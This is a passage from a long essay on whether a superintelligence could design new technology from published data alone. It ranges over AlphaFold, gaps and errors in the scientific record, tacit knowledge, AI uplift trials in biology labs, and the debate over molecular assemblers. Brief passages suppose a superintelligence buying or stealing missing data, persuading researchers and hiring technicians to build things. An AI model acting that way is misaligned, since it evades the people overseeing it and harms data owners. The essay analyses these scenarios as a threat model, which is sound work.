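The best evidence that archived data can replace experiments is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular structure. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen showed that an enzyme he had unfolded could refold by itself, so its sequence and the laws of physics are enough to determine its shape. An ideal reasoner could therefore calculate the shape, but the calculation is much harder for a physical computer, because a chain of 100 amino acids with only three possible positions each would have about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> possible shapes. AlphaFold avoids most of this calculation by using measured structures and the sequences of related proteins.

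Related sequences contain clues about which parts of a protein touch. Suppose positions 20 and 75 are far apart along the chain but next to each other in the folded protein, and a positive charge at one attracts a negative charge at the other. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein, unless another mutation reverses the other. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together. The mutual information between positions i and j measures how much one reveals about the other:

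$$I_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} P_{ij}(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{P_{ij}(a,b)}{P_i(a)\,P_j(b)}$$

Here P<sub>ij</sub>(a,b) is the share of related proteins with amino acid a at position i and b at position j. If half the proteins have a positive charge at position 20 and a negative one at 75, and the other half have the reverse, the mutual information is one bit. If the two positions vary independently, it is zero.

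But positions can also change together without touching. If 20 touches 75 and 75 touches 110, then 20 and 110 will be correlated too. Closely related species also share amino acids simply because they inherited them. From about 2009, researchers dealt with the indirect links by fitting a model to the whole sequence at once:

$$P(a_1,\ldots,a_L) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i h_i(a_i)+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}(a_i,a_j)\right)$$

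The h terms describe which amino acids each position favours, and the J terms describe direct links between pairs of positions. Pairs with strong direct links are usually in contact. In 2011 Debora Marks, Chris Sander and colleagues used these contacts to predict the overall folds of 15 proteins, with errors of about 0.3 to 0.5 nanometres. In the early 1990s biologists had suggested using correlated mutations, but few protein families had enough known sequences then.

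AlphaFold learned a more accurate version of this connection from measured structures. It builds a table with an entry for every pair of positions and revises it many times, using the fact that if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. It then places the atoms in space. In a 2020 competition, entrants had to predict structures that experimenters had measured but not yet made public. AlphaFold's median error for the protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a median error of 0.28 nanometres. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

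The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured protein structures, opened in 1971 with seven entries and had about 170,000 by 2020. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, measuring them all again would cost about $17 billion. Training AlphaFold on these structures took about 11 days.

The Protein Data Bank may have contained enough structures to train AlphaFold long before anyone built it. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues retrained a copy of AlphaFold on 10,000 protein chains, about 8 per cent of the usual number, and it became almost as accurate. The data bank passed 10,000 entries around 1999. This suggests that researchers measured many more structures than a good enough reasoner would have needed to learn how a protein's sequence determines its structure. It doesn't show that AlphaFold was possible in 1999, because the retrained copy still used modern sequence databases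 and the computers of the time were far too slow.

AlphaFold's success is harder to repeat in other fields. Generations of biologists had already measured the structures of many kinds of proteins and recorded them in a standard format. Evolution had also tested countless mutations, and the surviving sequences show which combinations work. AlphaFold still needs this evolutionary record, and its accuracy drops sharply when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. No such record exists for a new kind of machine, although a designer who builds with proteins, one proposed route to nanotechnology, can use some of the same data.

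### What AlphaFold misses

AlphaFold normally predicts one structure for each sequence, but many proteins work by moving between several. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues tested it on proteins that switch between two folds. AlphaFold found both folds for about a third of the proteins that were probably in its training data, but for only one of seven that were not. It is also unreliable at predicting how a single mutation changes a protein's stability.

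Knowing a protein's final shape does not reveal how the chain folds into it. In 2022, Carlos Outeiral and colleagues compared the folding pathways implied by several structure prediction programs with laboratory results. The programs did worse than a simple formula based on the chain's length. The Protein Data Bank can't help much with this because it consists mostly of folded structures, many from frozen crystals.

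Simulation can supply some of the missing data. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published BioEmu, which predicts the range of shapes a protein takes. They trained it on more than 200 milliseconds of simulated protein motion, along with known structures and laboratory measurements of stability. The simulations needed no new experiments, although the stability measurements came from earlier ones.

### The search for new laws

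The Large Hadron Collider has produced one of the largest data archives that might contain evidence of a new law of physics. Physicists usually search its data for specific particles predicted by theory. In a newer approach, a neural network learns what ordinary collisions look like and flags any that differ. ATLAS, one of the collider's two largest experiments, published such a search in 2023, and CMS, the other, tried five related methods in 2024. Neither found a significant sign of a new particle. Either the data contain no such particle, or the collisions that produce it look too ordinary for these networks to flag.

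New instances were more common. Eleven searches found them: two of Kepler data, one each of NEOWISE and Hubble data, three of Chandra data, three for viruses, and one of the Parkes recordings, which turned up a second radio burst in 2019. AlphaFold is the only example of a general rule, and no search produced a new law. Only the CRISPR search led to new mechanisms. The first fast radio burst and SAURON were new kinds of object, found without an explanation.

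The imbalance is partly a result of the methods. A network trained on known planets is designed to find more planets, not to produce a theory of how they form. These results are therefore weak evidence about what a superintelligence could infer from the same archives. AlphaFold is more informative because DeepMind was looking for a general rule, and the archive turned out to contain enough information to find one.

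### How recording choices limit later searches

Some limits come from how the data were searched, so a new search can remove them. Lorimer and colleagues looked only for bursts with a dispersion measure (DM) of up to 500. *A new fast radio burst in the datasets containing the Lorimer burst* (2019) describes that limit and reports a burst in the same data with a DM of nearly 1,200. Lochner gives another example, a program that described galaxies only by their shape and so could not detect one with an unusual colour. O'Ryan and Gómez searched small greyscale pictures that showed faint features poorly, but Hubble's original images still exist.

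Other limits are permanent because the necessary data were never recorded. Parkes detected the 2001 burst because its pulsar survey sampled the signal every millisecond in 96 frequency channels. Averaging over several seconds would have made the burst indistinguishable from the background. Few other surveys were both fast and sensitive enough to detect one, so nearly all the bursts that reached Earth before then are lost. NEOWISE viewed most of the sky for only a few days every six months. Among 229 sampled stars that the catalogue classed as regular pulsators, 42 had apparent periods close to six months or a year, which may just reflect the telescope's schedule. Hubble's images cover only the places astronomers chose to observe, including whatever lay in the background.

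In the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second. During the runs behind the ATLAS and CMS searches, each experiment stored about 1,000 of those crossings per second in full. Electronics and software chose them within moments, using rules physicists had designed around the kinds of particle they hoped to find. If those rules rejected the collisions that produced a new particle, no later analysis can recover them.

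## What the public record leaves out

Nobody has tried to measure most properties of most molecules, whereas the collisions that the Large Hadron Collider discarded at least happened inside a detector. Other measurements exist, but the people who made them never published them, described them too briefly for anyone to repeat, or keep them secret.

### Quantities nobody has measured

Redesigning a cell's chemistry requires knowing how fast its enzymes work. The usual measure is the turnover number, k<sub>cat</sub>, the largest number of molecules that one active site can convert in a second. According to Malli, Vasyutyn and Kim (2025), in *Advances in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Enzyme Kinetic Parameters*, experimenters have measured it for only about 1 per cent of the enzymes in UniProt, the main public database of proteins. Even for *E. coli*, perhaps the best-studied organism,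 laboratory values cover only about 10 per cent of enzyme reactions, as *Turnover number predictions for kinetically uncharacterized enzymes using machine and deep learning* notes. A large recent collection, described in *Predicting Enzyme Turnover Numbers and Enabling Rational Enzyme Evolution*, has 33,396 values for 13,833 enzymes, of which 6,260 are mutated versions of others.

Some of the values missing from databases are already in published papers. Wei, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the dark matter*, used a language model to read 137,892 papers and found 89,544 entries that were absent from BRENDA, a leading collection of enzyme data. A superintelligence could do this more accurately, and could also correct BRENDA, where up to 20 per cent of entries disagree with the papers they came from. But even if reading every paper doubled the number of enzymes with a measured rate, about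 98 per cent of enzymes would still lack one.

Calculation might fill much of this gap, because the laws behind the chemistry are known. In the standard theory, the rate depends on the height of an energy barrier, ΔG, that the molecules have to cross:

$$k_{\text{cat}} \approx \frac{k_B T}{h}\,e^{-\Delta G/RT}$$

Here T is the temperature and the other symbols are constants of nature. Because the rate depends exponentially on the barrier, an error in the barrier of 4.2 kilojoules per mole, about 1 per cent of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond, changes the calculated rate at room temperature by a factor of 5.4. Malli and colleagues say that calculating barriers this accurately is still too hard for most enzymes, but a superintelligence might find better approximations.

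For now, biologists use programs trained on the measured values. These programs explain about 50 to 70 per cent of the variation in measurements held back from training. If turnover numbers typically differ from the average by a factor of 30, a program that explains 60 per cent of the variation will typically be wrong by a factor of about 9. With errors that large, a designer would need a safety factor of about 43, instead of the 2 used in the earlier calculation about margins, to have the same chance of meeting one requirement.

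Most measured values for enzyme kinetics come from test tubes, and many database entries omit the temperature or acidity. *Proteomics and constraint-based modelling reveal enzyme kinetic properties of Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* compared database values with rates estimated in living algae and found a correlation of only 0.19.

Research on human genes is just as uneven. Biologists have identified practically all of them and could in theory study any one (*Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*), yet they still concentrate on genes that were already popular before the Human Genome Project finished in 2003. A US National Institutes of Health programme listed promising targets for Alzheimer's drugs, and 44 per cent of those genes had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease (*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*).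 Many genes that humans share with other species still have no known function. *Functional unknomics* switched off about 260 such genes in fruit flies, and losing some of them killed the flies.

Experiments that measure thousands of genes at once produce data on neglected genes too, but researchers usually write about the familiar ones. A superintelligence could go back to the full data tables, but it could not safely assume that neglected genes behave like well-studied ones. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* found that neglected genes tend to be evolutionarily younger and active in fewer tissues.

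Many materials lack published measurements of even basic properties. In 2015, Maarten de Jong and colleagues calculated how 1,181 inorganic crystals respond to stress. They noted that experimenters had measured the full set of values for only a very small fraction of known inorganic compounds. Their calculations usually came within about 15 per cent of the existing measurements. Other properties are harder to calculate. In *Combining the AFLOW GIBBS and Elastic Libraries* (2016), a quicker method reproduced the resistance of one class of crystals to shearing but missed their resistance to compression by a wide margin. Its estimates of how well they conduct heat also agreed poorly with experiment. Calculation can therefore replace some missing measurements but not others, and a designer needs a few real measurements to find out which.

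### Methods and results that papers leave out

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out in 2013 to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers, but completed only 50 experiments from 23 of them. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that none of the 193 experiments was described in enough detail for another laboratory to design a repeat without asking the original researchers questions. The papers often left out which reagent the researchers had used, how densely they had grown the cells, or how many cells they had injected into each mouse. The original researchers were very helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments, but for 32 per cent they were no help or never replied.

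A strong reasoner could guess many of the missing details. Suppose a paper leaves out five settings with ten plausible values each, which makes 100,000 combinations, or about 17 bits of missing information. If thousands of similar papers show that laboratories nearly always use one of two values for each setting, only 32 combinations are likely. The replication teams similarly filled some gaps with their own standard procedures. But guessing from common practice fails when the original experiment worked because somebody did something unusual.

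In the Reproducibility Project, 67 per cent of the full, peer-reviewed protocols still needed changes once the work began, and only 41 per cent of those changes were possible. Eleven papers never got a complete replication, and the experiments for four of them stopped without any result (*Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project*).

Some results never reach a journal. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials of 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration, which covered every trial the companies had registered. The agency had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and three were published with results that matched the agency's judgment. As a result, 94 per cent of the published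 trials looked positive, while the agency had judged 51 per cent of all the trials positive. The published trials made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did.

Turner's group was able to fill this gap with the agency's reviews, some of which were on its website and others of which had been released through freedom of information requests. Even without the reviews, anyone who knew that a trial had taken place could have guessed its result from the lack of a paper, because 22 of the 23 unpublished trials had not been positive. Public registers now list most new drug trials, which makes this kind of inference easier in medicine than in chemistry, which has no register of attempted reactions.

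Failed reactions are useful data. Paul Raccuglia and colleagues at Haverford College in Pennsylvania copied nearly 4,000 reactions, many of them failures, from old laboratory notebooks and used them to train a program to predict which conditions would produce crystals. In 2016 they reported that it chose working conditions for untried ingredients 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for experienced chemists. A program trained only on successes is unlikely to predict that any reaction will fail. The chemists had learned much of what the program learned from their own failed reactions, which they had not published.

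Many papers promise their underlying data "on request". *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research* (Gabelica and colleagues, 2022) reports on requests for data from 1,792 such papers. Of the authors contacted, 93.1 per cent declined or did not answer, and 6.9 per cent supplied usable data. Clinical trials do little better. *Evaluation of Data Sharing* (Danchev, Min and colleagues, 2021) examined 487 trials in three leading medical journals. Although 334 came with a promise to share data on individual patients, only two such datasets were public on a journal's website, and 17 of the 89 promised to a separate repository had been deposited. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* could obtain data for only four of 130 trials.

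A persuasive AI system might get more replies than Gabelica did, but the longer it waits, the more data will be lost. Timothy Vines and colleagues asked for the data behind 516 biology papers and estimated in 2014 that the odds of a dataset still existing fall by 17 per cent a year, to about a fortieth of their original level after 20 years.

### Errors in print

Some of what journals do print is wrong. About a decade before the cancer project finished, two drug companies tried to repeat dozens of landmark findings and reported success rates of 11 and 25 per cent, but they did not say which findings they had tested (*An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research*). The 50 experiments that the cancer project completed are better documented. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) judged 97 positive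 effects by five criteria, and 39 passed at least three. The typical effect was 85 per cent smaller the second time. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported on repeats of dozens of common biology experiments, and between 15 and 45 per cent succeeded, depending on the criterion. A failed repeat does not prove the original wrong, particularly when the paper left out much of the method. But a machine that accepted every published effect as reported would rely on many that are much weaker or absent.

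Optimists reply that a strong reasoner would notice which papers are inconsistent. Simple errors can already be found this way. *Willingness to Share Research Data* recalculated 1,148 results reported as statistically significant in 49 papers, using only the published numbers. It found 49 results whose p-values didn't match the other reported numbers, and 47 of these errors made the evidence look stronger. Papers whose authors did not share their data when asked contained 36 of the 49 errors but only about half of the results.

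Experts have caught subtler mistakes the same way. In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, announced that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Without needing to repeat any of the syntheses, other chemists examined the measurements published with the paper and argued that none of the materials was new. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that the team issued a correction in January 2026, revising its claims about novelty and about what the robots had made.

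False data are easier to detect in individual measurements than in a summary table, which gives a forger far fewer chances to make a mistake. The anaesthetist John Carlisle checked 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* and found false data in 44 per cent of those for which he had a spreadsheet of individual patients, but in only 2 per cent of the rest. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because he had sometimes asked for the spreadsheet when he was already suspicious. Forgery is also hardest to detect where little else has been published. Companies known as paper mills sell fabricated papers on human genes, and a fake paper about a neglected gene may have no real ones to contradict it, whereas thousands exist for a famous gene.

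### Skill that nobody has written down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1950s and 1960s that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called the untold part tacit knowledge. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, following a curve of radius

$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

where v is the speed, θ is the angle of lean and g is the strength of gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not help a beginner to stay upright. But a computer that controls the handlebars can use it directly. So some tacit knowledge is tacit only because of how people learn, and a machine could derive it from physics.

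In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied tacit knowledge in laboratories by following British groups that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser, from published descriptions. The only groups that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser. In one case, the length of an electrical lead mattered, but even successful builders did not know this at the time, so they could not have warned readers about it in a published description. People who copied a working laser got the length right without noticing.

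Collins later studied a measurement of how long a piece of sapphire keeps vibrating once set in motion. A Moscow group had reported very high values around 1980, and physicists in the West wanted sapphire for gravitational-wave detectors, but they could not match the figures for about 20 years. A Glasgow group finally matched them in 1999 with help from a visiting Moscow scientist. Part of his skill lay in choosing and greasing the thread that held the crystal, sometimes with grease from his own skin. A better reader might have suspected the thread, since friction there drains energy, but there would have been many other possible causes to consider. As a simple remedy, Collins proposed that papers report how long it took to get a measurement right.

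Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in 1995, after interviewing designers who described a craft that depended on judgement built over years of tests and passed from older colleagues to younger ones. They argued that if the testing and teaching stopped for long enough, the skill would be lost and the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". They also noted that later national programmes generally took longer than the Manhattan Project, although everyone knew by then that a bomb was possible.

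But several countries did rebuild the skill, mostly within about a decade of starting. The United States later had to do the same for Fogbank, a classified material used in its warheads. It stopped making Fogbank around 1989, then needed more in the 2000s, when it had few records and most of the experts had retired. The new batches failed at first. Engineers eventually discovered that the old process had relied on an impurity that the original workers didn't know was important. They got the process back only by experimenting in a real plant.

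Written records do preserve a fair amount of judgement. For *SciΠvot* (2026), 13 doctoral students and postdocs read the records of research projects they had never worked on and chose between two plans for what to do next. They picked the plan that matched the senior scientist's correction in 182 of 248 cases (73.4 per cent). Guessing would give 50 per cent, so this is the result one would expect if the records made the answer clear about 47 per cent of the time and people guessed otherwise. Those records were far fuller than a published paper, though. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests built on the tidy figures chosen for papers may miss.

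Videos show more of what papers leave out. A journal founded in 2006 publishes filmed experiments, and video sites have many more demonstrations by working scientists. Automated instruments also log temperatures and timings that no one would bother to write down, although a log of the sapphire measurement would probably not have included the grease.

### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

Since 2025, researchers have directly tested whether an AI system that has read the literature can make up for a person's lack of laboratory experience. In the largest trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to complete a series of biology tasks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2 per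 cent finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group. However, the AI group got somewhat further through the intermediate steps, and so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which supports the idea that video conveys skills that text does not.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that needed no laboratory. Those with AI help were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The difference between the two trials' results suggests that physical skill is the bottleneck.

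Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations from the laboratory trial and came to a different view. The AI models had often given wrong advice, so the novices' inexperience was not the only thing holding them back, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute had already reported in December 2025 that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from an AI model, and that those who consulted it more did better. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives no figures for that study. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more generally that inexperience is a weak protection against misuse.

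In a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, professional scientists likewise reported that they use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory work than with thinking (Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*).

All these trials concern established techniques, which thousands of people have already mastered. A superintelligence would not have to teach them to novices, because it could hire an experienced technician, like the one who mixed the vials in Yudkowsky's story. No such technician exists for a radically new technology. Until somebody discovers a detail like the importance of the lead's length, a superintelligence could not learn it by reading or hiring, though it might with a good enough simulation.

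### Trade secrets and classified data

A patent has to explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, so companies often leave manufacturing details out of their patents and guard them as trade secrets. They also keep raw data private. In a European project called MELLODDY, ten drug companies trained shared prediction models on their confidential test results without showing them to one another. Together they held more than 2.6 billion results on over 21 million molecules, roughly ten times as many results as the public database PubChem. The extra data improved predictions, but with diminishing returns, so the public record may already contain much of what can be learned from such data about ordinary drug-like molecules. The gains were larger for predictions of safety and of how the body processes a drug.

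Governments hold even more unpublished material. The historian Peter Galison estimated in 2004 that about five times as many pages are added to classified files each year as to the world's great libraries. Most of those pages have nothing to do with science, but some contain results from weapons tests and decades of work on materials and sensors.

How much secrecy hinders an outside reasoner depends on whether the secret is an idea or a measurement. Mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out the principles of public-key cryptography, which now protects most internet traffic, in the early 1970s. Academics in the United States found them independently within a few years, while GCHQ's work stayed secret until 1997. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secret files to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Reviewers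 judged the design credible, though nobody built it. A superintelligence should be better at this kind of rediscovery than any of these people. But it could not work out the result of a secret test this way if the available approximations were too crude to predict it.

A superintelligence might buy or steal data missing from the public record. Drug companies license their data, and laboratories will run a measurement for anyone who pays. Buying and stealing both leave traces that somebody could notice, much as experiments do, and stolen data is also harder to trust. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description of an American bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949. They spent the years between building the industry they needed and repeating many of the calculations and measurements, partly because they could not rule out that the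 Americans had planted the information.

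## A test case: designing molecular machines without experiments

The Soviet scientists who copied an American bomb knew the design worked because the Americans had already used it. Nobody has a working design for a molecular assembler, the technology that comes up most often in this dispute. An assembler would be a microscopic machine that builds other machines, including copies of itself, by moving reactive molecules to exact positions. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could design one mostly by thinking. Physicists and chemists have argued about the idea for more than 40 years. In 2026 experimenters reported carrying out some of the basic steps, so researchers can now check a few of the old calculations against experimental results.

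### Drexler's proposals

K. Eric Drexler's paper *Molecular engineering* (1981) described a route to such machines. Cells are full of working machines made of protein. Drexler proposed designing new proteins that would assemble themselves into simple machines, which would then build a second generation out of compact, stiff parts. Strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, would hold these parts together in all three dimensions. The second generation would not need water, so it could use molecular fragments too reactive for ordinary chemistry. It would build molecules by mechanically guiding reactive parts to chosen positions, a method called mechanosynthesis.

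Chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein folds, which seemed to rule out the first step. Drexler replied that an engineer needs only some proteins that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10<sup>1300</sup> sequences, so even if only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, there would be 10<sup>600</sup> to choose from. He turned out to be right. In 2003, 17 years before AlphaFold could reliably predict natural structures, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and its measured structure closely matched their design.

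The same argument applies to anyone designing without a laboratory, because they can ignore every molecule that is hard to predict. But they still have to know which molecules those are, and Kuhlman and Baker's software relied partly on measured protein structures.

Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced a general audience to the assembler, a proposed machine that would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*). His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) analysed gears, bearings, mechanical arms and whole factories made of diamond-like materials and working in a vacuum. One of the gears has only about 3,500 atoms.

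Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering and describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law" (quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler*). The engineer picks designs that are easy to analyse, even if better ones exist, and leaves wide margins for error. The computers in *Nanosystems* use sliding rods because Drexler could calculate their behaviour more easily than that of tiny electronic circuits.

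Eric Drexler's model was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian schoolteacher who showed in 1903 that rockets could reach space, using only Newton's laws and the energy in known fuels. But engineers could not make the Saturn V's engines burn steadily from theory alone. Showing that a machine is possible can therefore be far easier than planning how to build it.

Drexler's side has said much the same. *Looking Forward*, a chapter of a 1991 book by Drexler and two colleagues, claims that the science of 40 years earlier was enough to analyse molecular nanotechnology but not to build it. Another chapter, *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, calls the precise path and timetable unpredictable.

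### How much heat moves the arm

Everything in a machine jiggles at room temperature, and an assembler's arm has to hold its tip within a fraction of an atom's width of the target. If the arm behaves like a spring of stiffness k<sub>s</sub>, heat gives it an average energy of ½k<sub>B</sub>T in each direction, where T is the temperature and k<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. A spring displaced by x stores ½k<sub>s</sub>x². Setting the two equal gives the typical error:

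$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k_s}} = \sqrt{\frac{4.1 \times 10^{-21}\ \text{J}}{10\ \text{N/m}}} \approx 0.02\ \text{nm}$$

Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the typical error is about an eighth of a bond length. If the nearest site for an unwanted reaction is a full bond length away, heat will carry the tip that far less often than once in ten trillion attempts. If the site is half a bond length away, this will happen about once in 6,500 attempts, or about once in 11 million if the stiffness is doubled.

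A stiffness of 10 newtons per metre is realistic for diamond. A solid diamond arm 100 nanometres long would have to be about 16 nanometres thick to be that stiff. Protein is a few hundred times less stiff, so a protein arm of the same length would have to be around 70 nanometres thick.

This calculation needs no new measurements, only nineteenth-century statistical physics and the known stiffness of diamond. It refutes the claim that heat alone makes atomic positioning impossible. But it treats the tip as a ball on a spring and leaves out the chemistry, so the fragment might still bond to the wrong atom or fail to detach from the tool. The formula also doesn't show how to build the arm. Robert Freitas, one of the main researchers on such machines, treated reliable operation at room temperature as an assumption that still needed analysis.

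### Fingers, surfaces and friction

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of buckyballs, made the most famous objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He argued that an assembler would have to control every atom taking part in a reaction, not just the one it was adding. The fingers needed for this would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often bond to the finger and not come off.

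Smalley concluded that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". A year earlier, he had said that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reprints the two remarks side by side.

Drexler answered in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published the exchange in December 2003. He said his designs had no such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes have none either, yet they control reactions precisely by holding a few molecules in the right position. Smalley accepted the comparison but raised a new objection. In a passage that *grey goo is unlikely* reproduces, he wrote that controlling a reaction takes "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes work in water, and he did not see how chemistry in water could produce steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied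 that his machines would work dry and use mechanical force to drive reactions, but neither man persuaded the other.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with microscopes, later said that Smalley raised important criticisms but misunderstood key parts of the proposal (IEEE Spectrum, *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*).

Richard Jones, a British physicist, made a more careful case in his book *Soft Machines* (2004) and later essays. He argued that nature's soft machines make use of heat and stickiness, while rigid machines would constantly have to resist them, though he did not claim that Drexler's machines would break a law of physics. He also doubted that small parts would keep their designed shapes, because surface atoms lack neighbours on one side and often rearrange to form new bonds. Friction is a related worry, because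 a part 10 nanometres across has a million times more surface for its volume than a part one centimetre across, so energy lost at surfaces matters far more.

Drexler's designs deal with the first problem by covering exposed surfaces with hydrogen, which uses up the spare bonds. Simulations support this to some extent. In them, bare diamond particles a few nanometres wide partly turn into shells like buckyballs, while particles covered in hydrogen keep the diamond structure. To reduce friction, Drexler proposed surfaces whose atoms do not line up, so that the surfaces cannot lock together. In 2004 a group in Leiden measured the friction on a tiny flake of graphite and found that it almost vanished when they turned the flake out of line with the surface below. This shows that friction need not be prohibitive, although one clean flake is much simpler than a machine with thousands of moving parts.

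Keeping the machine clean is harder. In ordinary air, a molecule strikes each atomic site on an exposed surface every few nanoseconds, and many of these molecules would react with a bare radical (an atom or fragment with an unpaired electron). A factory would have to bring in raw materials and release products without letting in stray molecules. The collision rate follows from known physics, but a working entrance requires detailed design and probably testing.

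### What calculations could predict

Chris Phoenix, an advocate of molecular manufacturing, debated these problems with Moriarty by letter in 2004 and 2005. Moriarty said that even the most basic proposed reaction was close to impossible in practice. He asked how an experimenter would use one molecular tool to find and prepare another. In his own work, getting a microscope tip that could both image atoms and move molecules took a lot of patience. He had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip.

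Phoenix put more weight on the number of possible routes. In *Developing Molecular Manufacturing* (2005) he wrote that any of several might work and that further study was needed to choose one. That is a good reason to expect at least one to work, but a builder has to commit to a particular route. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* has a similar gap, since it says that present-day engineers could design the whole factory except for the device that does the mechanosynthesis.

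A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the subject in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It accepted that theorists could calculate a good deal, but judged that nobody could reliably predict which reactions would be attainable, how fast, accurate and efficient the machines would be, or what the best way to develop them was. The committee recommended funding researchers who could connect the theory to experimental demonstrations.

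Freitas and Merkle tried to work out the chemistry by computer. In 2008 they published a set of nine molecular tools made of hydrogen, carbon and germanium, along with 65 reaction sequences, with 328 steps in all, for building diamond and making more of the tools. The calculations took more than 100,000 hours of processor time and covered 354 unwanted side reactions. Unlike a general argument that assemblers are possible, this work gave experimenters specific reactions to try.

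These calculations use density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics that is fast enough for molecules of this size. The laws of quantum mechanics are not in doubt, but the approximation's error can be larger than the energy difference that determines which way a reaction goes.

An earlier simulation shows how much the result can depend on the method. In 2004 David Mann and colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, simulated a tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. titotal, the computational physicist who analysed the falling apple, describes this work in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Attaching the pair to the diamond released about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away then took about 5, and lifting the pair off with it took roughly 1 electronvolt less than leaving it behind. A germanium version of the tool left the pair in place in one of five simulated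 attempts, and a silicon version never did. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool worked every time.

titotal found a success rate of 100 per cent suspicious, because the carbon would end up in the higher-energy state each time. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that vibrations, which the first calculation probably neglected, might explain it. Five simulations are also very few, and one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 70 per cent. A better theorist might have settled the disagreement, but an experiment could have settled it too, without anyone having to know which simulation to trust.

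Moriarty agreed to try mechanosynthesis on diamond, and the project began in 2008. He told titotal that ten months of work produced only a few blurred images of the surface. On silicon, an experimenter can restore a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to move the tip to a separate metal sample, repair it there, and move it back. His group switched to silicon and managed to flip pairs of atoms on its surface mechanically. A superintelligence might have foreseen the trouble with tips, since diamond was known to be hard. But the problem doesn't appear in Freitas and Merkle's reactions, because a simulated tool is always in the right place and in perfect condition.

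### Placing carbon atoms by hand

Experimenters had moved single atoms long before this. In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM wrote the company's name by sliding 35 xenon atoms across a metal surface. In 2003 a group in Osaka used mechanical force to pull a chosen silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. But *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of the few researchers in the field, says that papers on diamond mechanosynthesis stopped in 2011.

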